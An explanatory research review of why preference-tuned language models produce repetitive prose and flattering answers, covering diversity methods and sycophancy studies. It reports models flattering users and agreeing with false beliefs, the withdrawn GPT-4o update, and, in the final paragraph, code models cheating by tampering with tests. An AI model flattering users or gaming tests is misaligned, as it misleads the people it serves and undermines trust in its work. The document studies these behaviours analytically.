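The method proposed by Slocum and colleagues starts from the fact that the KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(new model ‖ starting model) = cross-entropy − entropy

Entropy measures how widely the new model spreads its probability over different answers. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the starting model finds those answers on average. Ordinary preference tuning uses β for both. Soft Preference Learning, as they call their method, gives entropy its own setting, α, and maximizes

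average r + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimum is then

π* ∝ π_ref^(β/α) × exp(r/α)

which is the ordinary optimum when α equals β.

In an earlier example, the starting model wrote the plain story nine times as often as the circus story, while raters preferred the circus story 2 to 1. With ordinary tuning at β = 1, the circus story makes up only 18% of the output because the starting model's strong bias toward the plain story dominates. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that share to 99% because the majority's preference then dominates. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the share is 62%, close to the 67% of raters who prefer the circus story.

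Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α from 0.1 to 1.1. The answers became more varied and, at high settings, worse. The best results came between ordinary tuning and α = 1, the setting at which the output should match the raters' votes. One reason may be that the votes are noisy. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement is probably error, which a model that matched every vote share would reproduce.

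Raising the sampling temperature also makes a model's output more varied, but it acts on one word at a time. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The share of 200-word stories with at least one such word then rises from 2% to 87%. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the ordinary model's stories about Dr. Amelia ended in scraps of computer code. Changing α flattens the probabilities of whole texts but keeps their order, so a text full of nonsense remains less likely than a coherent one. Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on nine pairings of a quality measure with a variety measure. Their method offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature on all nine, and beat every other sampling method they tried on six.

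All these models learned from the same pooled comparisons, so the difference in variety came from how strongly each was optimized. Pooling could still determine which story the model writes most often. In the four-story example, the plain story would be the most common at α = 1, although no rater likes it best. Slocum and colleagues prove that, apart from the starting model's influence, α = 1 gives each answer a share equal to the proportion of people who like it best. But for more than two answers, the proof assumes that a single set of scores predicts people's first choices, which isn't true when raters split into groups with opposing tastes.

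### Rewarding answers for being different

Two methods from 2025 modify DPO to account for how much an answer differs from other answers to the same prompt, which an ordinary reward score does not measure.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues kept the DPO formula but changed how the answer pairs are chosen. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. DPO commonly uses the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Their method, DivPO, instead uses the most unusual answer near the top as the preferred one and the most common answer near the bottom as the rejected one. A setting called ρ determines how far from the top and bottom these answers can be. By the simplest measure, an answer is unusual if the model gives it a low probability.

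In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was trained to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. A program, not raters, gave each answer 1 point if it was in the right format and 0 if not. Before this training, the model named more than 10% of its people Astrid. The table covers 10,000 answers from each model. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is an average over names, cities and occupations.

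| Training | Valid answers | Distinct values as a share of valid answers | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Llama's own | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| DPO on a fixed set of answers | 99.3% | 20.4% | about 2,030 |
| DPO on new answers at each step | 99.99% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| DivPO on new answers at each step | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

Lanchantin and colleagues report the figures in the third column, which make the loss of variety under DPO look larger than it was. The trained models gave more than twice as many valid answers, and names repeat more often as a list of people grows. But DPO on new answers did reduce variety, because it produced fewer distinct values from twice as many valid answers.

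Every valid answer earned the same reward, so neither a shared taste nor an average of tastes can explain that loss. It fits the mechanism Sinha and colleagues describe, in which a model that learns from its own answers is trained most on those it already tends to give. DPO on a fixed set of answers, which lacks this feedback, nearly doubled the number of distinct values.

The paper's best-known result, a 74.6% increase in story diversity over DPO, comes from a task in which models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. The reward model scored DivPO's lists 6.4% lower than DPO's. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used "witness", "global" and "perspective" heavily, while the DivPO model used almost twice as many different words. The original Llama then expanded the keywords into one-paragraph stories, which showed a similar trade-off. Higher settings of ρ gave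 more variety and slightly lower scores.

On general requests, DivPO made answers more varied without lowering their quality, up to a point. At ρ = 0.4, its answers had 46% more distinct words than DPO's. They were rated better than GPT-4 Turbo's by a model judge 42.5% of the time, compared with 38.8% for DPO's, a small difference given the uncertainty. At ρ = 0.5, where every answer counts as near the top or the bottom, the number of distinct words rose further but the win rate fell to 32.8%.

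#### Learning more from unusual human stories

Chung and Padmakumar, who both worked on *LiteraryTaste*, also worked with colleagues on *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), which used complete human stories as training data. The data contained about 421,000 responses from Reddit's writing-prompts forum, where many prompts were answered by several people. Readers' upvotes determined which of two stories for the same prompt was treated as the preferred one.

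The researchers calculated each story's deviation, which is the average distance between its embedding and those of the other stories for the same prompt. They multiplied each pair's weight in DPO by the deviation of the winning story. They scaled the weights so that pairs won by the most typical story for a prompt had a weight of zero, and the model learned nothing from them.

The best version, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, came close to the human stories in variety of content and fell slightly short in variety of style. It scored almost as well as GPT-4o on a reward model fitted to the Reddit votes. Five members of the research team compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the best story to be in the new model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24% of the time, and they judged the new model's set more varied every time. When they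 compared the new model with ordinary DPO, they judged the new model's set more varied 62% of the time and DPO's 26% of the time, while the difference in quality was not significant.

However, the judges read summaries, so they couldn't assess the quality of the prose. A model can also produce variety by ignoring the prompt. One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." In the examples Chung and colleagues print, GPT-4o wrote about an anxious new ruler three times and an anxious new manager once. The new model wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm, and a child who discovers while diving that the family hunts marine spirits. Judging by its summary, the last story has no clear connection to a king.

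The ordinary DPO model is more informative about causes than the new method. It was trained on the pooled votes of a large crowd, with β = 0.1, and its stories were still more varied than those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. Pooled choices and a small β were not enough to make this model as repetitive as the commercial ones. Chung and colleagues suggest that the varied human stories in the training data kept its stories varied, which would support the imitation account. But the commercial models also had much more training, on many other kinds of task.

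### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the prompting method of Zhang and colleagues, requires no training. A user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five jokes with their probabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the most likely response is then a set of jokes with a spread similar to that in the model's pretraining data, rather than the single most probable joke that a request for one would tend to produce.

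In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Asking only for answers with probabilities below a threshold increased variety further.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain request for five answers without probabilities. In the table, the embedding scores run from 0 to 100, and people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

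| Measure of variety | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embeddings | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embeddings | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embeddings | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people's ratings | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people's ratings | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people's ratings | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list achieved 59% of the full gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes, as measured by the embedding scores. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) compared prompts that ask for one answer, two answers or all the answers at once, and found that asking for all of them gave the most varied set. Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling therefore seems to come from asking for several answers together. The probabilities may still matter for longer texts, since people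 found the stories from plain lists hardly more varied than those from separate requests.

Liu and colleagues also found that the model giving the most varied answers differs from request to request. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the best possible total. The best of 18 models averaged 23.8% on requests from real users. Choosing the best model for each request with hindsight would have raised that to 33.0%, and a program trained to guess the best model reached 26.3%. Part of the gain from hindsight is luck, since it always takes the highest of 18 scores, but the gain still suggests that the models aren't interchangeable.

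#### Where the variety went

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any variety it brings out must already be in the model. Tuning changed which answers the model gives to a simple request but didn't erase the others. This agrees with the experiment by Fortier and colleagues, in which a cheerful opening phrase was enough to make a base model repeat itself.

The success of verbalized sampling doesn't show that typicality bias caused the repetition, although Zhang and colleagues derived the method from that theory. Pooling raters' preferences, a shared taste for flashy phrases and strong optimization could all make a model favor one joke while it remains able to produce others. The method also increased variety after SFT, after preference tuning and after RLVR, so the results don't single out one training stage as the cause.

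Asking for lists can also make a model look more varied than it is. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt, in lists of five. Suppose a model gives everyone the same five jokes, so that all six lists are identical. Two jokes picked at random from the 30 would still match only 17% of the time (5 out of 29). If most users pick the first joke or the safest one, their texts will remain alike.

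Prompting also restores only part of the lost variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen and Llama models of different sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but with ordinary prompts, larger tuned models wrote less varied stories than smaller tuned ones. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm first, or to write several stories together, made their stories more varied, but still less varied than those of the base models.

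### Changing what the model imitates

Springer and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the example answers used in SFT. In their training runs, a model's output became less varied as it fitted these answers more closely and as they added more examples. They argue that SFT teaches a model how to respond, which developers want, but also passes on the narrow range of subjects in the examples.

Their method separates the two. During pretraining, each document follows a short description of its topic, field, events and named people or places. The model learns to write such a description and then a text that fits it. During SFT, the example answers also have descriptions, but the training loss excludes these descriptions. The model therefore learns to write a good answer for a given description without learning which descriptions are common among the examples. When someone asks for a story, the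 model writes a description, drawing on the range it saw in pretraining, and then writes the story.

On the "Once upon a time" test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Across their tests, Springer and colleagues report up to six times less collapse than with standard SFT. But the descriptions must be included from pretraining onward, so a developer can't simply apply the method to a finished model.

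As in OLMo, variety fell during SFT, which did not use raters' choices. The experiment also supports part of an earlier guess, that SFT determines what a model writes about. Springer and colleagues did not add preference tuning afterwards, so it is unknown whether that would remove the variety.

If models take on the range of the examples they imitate, better examples should help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tested this with human data. It measured how often two answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models began with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where it measured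 the similarity of programs instead, the ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

These results are compatible with Springer's, and both fit the imitation account. More fine-tuning data reduced variety when the examples were narrow, and brought it close to the human level when the examples were a representative sample of human answers. The results also suggest that ordinary SFT can preserve variety without a special objective if the examples are varied enough.

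It is less clear how well this works for fiction, which the September paper did not test. The paper proves that the difference between the model's match rate and the human one can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from human answers to the model's. That is a useful limit for a survey question with five options. In a 500-word story, however, an error that adds 0.01 per word produces a divergence of 5, whose square root is 2.2. Two match rates can't differ by more than 1 anyway, so the limit is uninformative here. Still, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's models, fine-tuned on single authors' books, show that fine-tuning can move a model's prose far from its usual style.

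Two other methods from 2026 combine the variety of a base model's writing with a finished assistant's reliability. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a model to insert markers that open passages written more like a base model's output. Annotators rated its stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality. The method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues a base model's pretraining on varied creative writing, which leaves the model unable to follow instructions reliably. To restore that ability, the method adds the difference between the finished assistant's weights and the original base model's, scaled by a setting from 0 to 1, and then applies reinforcement learning.

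### More varied, but better?

A new lab has built a model on the view that training causes the sameness of AI prose. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), a hands-on test from August, found the model's writing less predictable but not necessarily better. The reviewer was tired of groups of three and "not X, but Y", so such a model should have appealed to them. This is one reviewer's opinion rather than a measurement, but it suggests that removing familiar patterns isn't enough to improve the writing.

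A higher temperature is enough to make text less predictable, but readers want a wider choice of good stories. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore proposes measuring variety only among outputs that meet a minimum standard of quality. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories with 100 different plots, but only ten are readable, while a tuned model writes 95 readable stories that share 15 plots. The base model is far more varied by an ordinary measure, but a reader would find only ten readable plots in its batch and 15 in the tuned model's. If 30 of the base model's stories were readable, the base model would offer more choice.

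DivPO and Chung's method both use reward models to check quality, but *WritingPreferenceBench* found that, given two pieces of creative writing, standard reward models could hardly identify which one trained raters preferred. The same weakness that kept reward models from preventing formulaic prose could also keep them from detecting when the prose gets worse.

Measures of variety can also miss the kind of sameness that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the way stories begin and the way their emotions rise and fall became less varied, even when the training used techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper points out that researchers have judged such techniques by word choice and embeddings, which may not capture these patterns. A model could change the hero's name and the setting in every story, yet begin each one the same way and end it with the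 same reconciliation. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward. If so, training that rewards variety in one feature can still make others less varied.

### Training on one person's preferences

None of these methods changes whose preferences count. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooling people's preferences serves an "average user" who doesn't exist. Some people want a short definition and others a long explanation with examples, and neither group is wrong. A model could adapt to each user by keeping their past requests in its prompt, learning a numerical profile of them, or adding a small set of adjustable weights. Gârbacea acknowledges that such a model could flatter people's existing views or manipulate people, and proposes keeping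 the same safety limits for everyone.

The argument contains two different predictions about what pooling does. In one, the pooled model gives a compromise that partly satisfies everyone, which a diagram shows in an empty region between groups of users. In the other, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, so the model becomes direct, with no compromise. The theory allows both. A compromise wins if it is among the answers that raters compare and enough of them rank it second, as with the plain story. If raters only compare direct answers with qualified ones, the majority's favorite wins. Only the compromise would explain prose that nobody loves or strongly dislikes.

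Personalization also wouldn't necessarily make a model less repetitive for any one reader. If the three camps in the four-story example each had their own model, trained with a small β, two random users would get the same kind of story about a third of the time, instead of nearly always. But the circus fan would still get the circus story every time, unless the training also included something like Slocum's separate setting for variety.

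Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks that depend on knowing the user. These gains show that information about the user is useful, but not that it makes the prose less formulaic.

None of the studies described here compared the prose of models trained on single raters with that of a model trained on the pool, which would be the most direct test of whether pooling raters' choices makes the favored story blander. *LiteraryTaste* comes closest because it fitted models to single readers, but those models only predicted choices and didn't write any prose. The remedies show only that repetition can be reduced while the raters' choices stay pooled.

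The time needed from each reader may be one obstacle. At the slowest pace in *LiteraryTaste*, three minutes per pair, 10,000 choices from one person would take 500 hours, or about twelve weeks of full-time reading, and the person's taste might change along the way. A faster approach would start with a model already tuned on pooled preferences and adjust it with a few hundred choices from each person. But every copy would start with the pooled model's habits, so if they all still wrote about the lighthouse keeper, that wouldn't show that the individual readers wanted him.

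## Flattery, hedging and other behaviour trained on approval

Raters also compare advice, explanations and answers to factual questions, so whatever made the lighthouse keeper so common in fiction should have affected those kinds of writing too. The main theories about the cause predict different effects.

| Explanation | On a contested question | With a user who is wrong | Length and format |
|---|---|---|---|
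| Pooling of different preferences | A compromise, or the majority's view for everyone | The same answer whatever the user believes | The majority's favorite format for everyone |
| A bias that raters share | Whatever raters slightly favor, exaggerated | Agreement with every user, if raters like agreement | More length and formatting than raters would ask for |
| Imitation of other assistants | The teacher model's usual answer | As much agreement as the teacher shows | The teacher's format, even where nobody compared answers |

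### When optimization increases agreement

Researchers call flattery by a model sycophancy, a term that covers both excessive praise and agreement with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed the case where a user believes something false and the model can either agree or correct them.

Suppose a share p of the starting model's answers agree with the mistake. At the exact optimum of preference tuning, that share changes by

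p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all answers. (The paper's own β is the inverse of this one.) Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, p is zero and training can't change that.

For example, if the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one, agreement rises to 34% at β = 1 and to 76% at β = 0.1. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time reaches 7% at β = 0.1.

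When optimization is weak, only the average scores matter, but when it is strong, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 1. The agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.1, so under weak optimization (β = 1) their share falls from 30% to 29%. Under strong optimization (β = 0.1) it rises to 99%, and nearly all of those answers are the charming kind.

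The scores come from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if one score per answer can reproduce the raters' choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the votes and still score lower, because a few that almost everyone rejects can outweigh a mild preference for the rest. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers win 54% of all votes but have the lower average score.

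The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding a user's false belief to questions from factual tests, for instance "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most questions, but scored the agreeing answers higher on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

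The researchers next had a model write several answers to each question without telling it which side to take, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the scripted answers had shown a lean toward it, and rarer on the others. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it, but it shows that the lean carries over from scripted answers to ordinary ones.

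A version of the model tuned by reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than the SFT version. That can happen even if training favours the truthful answer on most questions, because training has little effect on questions the model already answers correctly nearly every time.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop the increase, β × ln(m₁/m₀). This is 0.2 points in the first example and 0.57 in the example with the charming answers. They haven't trained a model with this penalty. That would require a program that reliably detects agreement, and soft endorsement can look much like neutrality.

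### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

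A small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and most automated evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

The episode shows that a deployed model can please the people who test it and still be worse for them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. If the primary reward signal had been restraining flattery, then approval data can't all favor flattery to the same degree, though OpenAI doesn't say how much of that signal came from raters' choices.

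### Averaging, or a shared liking for agreement

A flattering model tells both supporters and opponents of a policy that they are right. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias they study isn't a tilt toward one side of a debate, and that it can exist for users on both sides at once. A shared liking for agreement can produce this pattern, because raters who disagree about the policy may all prefer an answer that supports whoever asked. Averaging alone doesn't explain it, since a model that learned the average of many people's opinions would give everyone the same answer.

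Flattery might also arise from raters who favor answers that match their own beliefs. The effect then depends on whose questions they rate. Suppose 60% of people support a policy, and everyone picks the answer that matches their own view 80% of the time. If they rate answers to strangers' questions, the supportive answer wins 56% of the votes no matter who asked. At β = 0.1, a model that started out balanced would support the policy in 92% of its answers, even when opponents ask, so the view held by 40% of people would appear in only 8%.

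Suppose people rate the answers to their own questions, and an answer supporting a position gets 80% of the votes when a supporter asked and 20% when an opponent did. If the reward model can infer the user's side from the question, the tuned model will agree with nearly everyone, even though nobody in the example prefers flattery itself.

Gwern remarked that the only panel that avoids pooling raters' preferences is the current user. Such a panel rewards the kind of ghost story that user enjoys, but it may also reward agreement with the user's false beliefs.

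Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more flattery when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT work this way, since users rate replies to their own messages.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how affirming answers affect users. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where most human judges had found them at fault, then read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be affirming or not. In both experiments, people rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who received affirming answers were also less willing to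 apologize or make amends, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

Commercial models already behave much like the affirming chatbot. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted that each writer was in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models' answer was that the writer was not at fault.

Outside raters seem less fond of flattery. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as flattery or extra length, while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, and the majority chose the flattering version in about half of 100 pairs. Language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85%.

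The two studies fit the conjecture, since people in the user's position liked affirmation while outsiders were indifferent to it. But the outsiders saw crude flattery, such as "your insightful question", while Cheng's participants got plausible advice about a quarrel. People who only imagined a quarrel favored the affirming answers about as much as people who discussed their own, which is weak evidence against the idea that personal involvement matters most.

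Because the model judges prefer flattery, a developer could train a model to flatter without asking any person for approval. OLMo learned to flatter even from pairs that nobody had judged.

### Length, lists and vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind four public reward models. When only one of two answers was in list form, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. If these figures reflected real preferences, and a model started with each feature in half its answers, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 would have lists in 99.8% of answers and jargon in 85%.

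The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Even a tiny bonus for lists will decide almost every pair that is otherwise equal, so the gap between this figure and the 65.5% isn't necessarily an exaggeration. The human majority preferred the lists about as often, so in this case the models had learned a real human preference.

For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. The jargon result fits the prediction that training turns a slight preference into a strong one. Vagueness fits less well, because the people who compared the rewritten answers didn't share the reward models' preference for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Across all five features they tested, people liked an answer slightly less when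 it had more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model scored it higher (+0.36).

Haste may explain part of the difference. Most of the people who compared the rewritten answers had to justify their choices in detail, and they may have read more carefully than the raters who produced the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may use "longer is better" as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't measure this.

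#### Hedging

Vagueness is the closest thing to hedging in these measurements, but the two aren't the same. "Exercise supports health" is vague, while "exercise probably lowers blood pressure, though the effect varies" is specific and hedged. If pooling ratings favors answers that few raters dislike, it should favor hedged ones, since a qualified statement gives raters little to object to.

The evidence for this is weak. People who relied heavily on a model did write more neutral essays, but pooling raters' preferences may not have been the cause. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small Llama model against a public reward model and measured how much confidence it expressed. Ordinary tuning for approval made this model neither more hedged nor more assertive.

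To correct a different bias, toward long answers, the researchers deducted points for every additional word. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training had shifted the model toward other features that the reward model scored highly. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases of this kind, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. A developer who penalized "not X but Y" could likewise end up with more of some other showy figure of speech.

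A model can also be overconfident in its probabilities while hedging in its words. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model tuned with a small β puts nearly all its probability on one option in multiple-choice tests, even when it is often wrong. If raters like cautious wording, the same training could make the model begin each of those answers with "it depends".

### One view for everyone

In Slocum and colleagues' example of a contested question, 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is to raise the minimum wage, and the rest are divided among three other policies. Pooling raters' preferences could lead a model to recommend raising the minimum wage nearly every time. If most raters' second choice was an answer describing all four policies, the model could learn to give that answer instead.

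In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested how models come to favor one view. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable solutions that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 to favor one side, then asked them new questions, neutrally or with instructions to take a particular side.

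After supervised fine-tuning on one side's answers, Llama chose that side on nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. The training used no comparisons between answers, so imitation alone can make a model one-sided, even on subjects its examples never covered.

The model also became harder to steer. Before the training, it could follow instructions to take either side on 88% of the questions, but afterwards it could do so on 0.9%. It hadn't lost the opposing view, though, and still leaned toward the requested side on average when it wrote freely instead of choosing between two options. A little extra training in recognizing which answer expressed which value raised the share of questions on which it could take either side to 95%, while it still favored the trained side by default on 90%. Similarly, asking for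 several jokes at once had recovered variety that a simple request didn't bring out.

Dierking and colleagues then used RLHF and varied how one-sided the preference data were. The table gives the share of new questions on which Llama chose the majority's side by default. β is converted so that a small value means strong optimization.

| Preference data | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 92% |
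| 75% to 25% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% to 45% | 47% | 70% |

Unanimous data produced as much collapse as data with a three-to-one majority. So if a model always gives one view, that does not prove its developer pooled the preferences of people who disagreed.

The experiment doesn't fully imitate disagreement among raters, because no question received a split vote. The researchers created the 75/25 data by reversing the label on a random quarter of the questions, and the reward model learned to favor the majority's side as a general rule. With the 55/45 data, the reward models favored that side much less consistently, on about two thirds of the new questions, which is close to the 70% for the tuned model. Dierking and colleagues attribute the weaker collapse to smaller score gaps. But at β = 0.001, even a lead of 0.005 points would multiply the odds by 148 at the exact optimum, so which side scored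 higher may have mattered more than the size of the gap.

Each question had only two options, so a compromise couldn't win. The experiment tests whether a minority's view disappears, but not whether pooling produces bland answers between the two sides. Dierking and colleagues also say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, which developers train on many goals at once.

Their results on survey questions show why a deployed model's opinions are hard to trace to any one cause. They selected political questions that most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans answered in opposite ways. Llama already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions before any of this one-sided training.

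### Which predictions came first

Researchers had reported sycophancy in language models by 2022, so Shapira and colleagues built their theory to explain a known behaviour. They also used it to predict which questions would draw more sycophantic answers under optimization, and then checked those predictions. Their conjecture about users who rate answers to their own questions also goes beyond the known facts. It fits the GPT-4o episode, but they published it ten months after OpenAI withdrew the update, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction of that episode.

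Bharadwaj and colleagues picked their five features because language models were already known for them. Cheng and colleagues registered their experiments in advance, but to measure how affirmation affects users, not where it comes from. Dierking and colleagues set out to test whether training toward one view weakens access to others, and found that it does. None of these studies planned, before seeing the data, to test whether pooling raters' preferences or a bias the raters share better explains the behaviour. Anyone who derives flattery from a shared bias today already knows that models flatter.

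The conjecture would be fairly easy to test. People could write questions that contain their own beliefs, some of them false, and then they and a group of strangers could rate the same pairs of answers. If the conjecture is right, a reward model fitted to the writers' ratings should favor agreement with those beliefs more than one fitted to the strangers' ratings. If both models favor it equally, a general liking for answers that agree with the question would be the better explanation.

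### How prose differs from facts and code

Small biases in raters' preferences matter more for stories than for factual answers, because a story has no correct answer to outweigh them. Suppose raters value a pleasing feature at 0.2 points and correctness at 2 points, and the responses being compared start out equally likely. At β = 0.1, a story with the feature would become about seven times as likely as an equally good story without it. On a factual question, a correct answer without the feature would become about 66 million times as likely as a wrong answer with it.

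Correctness can outweigh the bias only if the raters or the reward model can identify the correct answer. If they can't, they rate a factual answer much as they would a story, by how pleasing it is. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested gave false answers the higher average score on about a third of the questions, even though the questions had known answers. Advice about a quarrel is closer to fiction, because there is usually no correct answer to check it against.

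Code is further from fiction because automatic tests can check whether it works. Models trained on such tests sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with them. Like flattery, this cheating comes from optimizing an imperfect reward, and Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in such a reward as a mistake in specifying the task. But no rater has to like the code for the cheating to be rewarded, so the cheating is not evidence about raters' tastes, whether shared or averaged by a developer.
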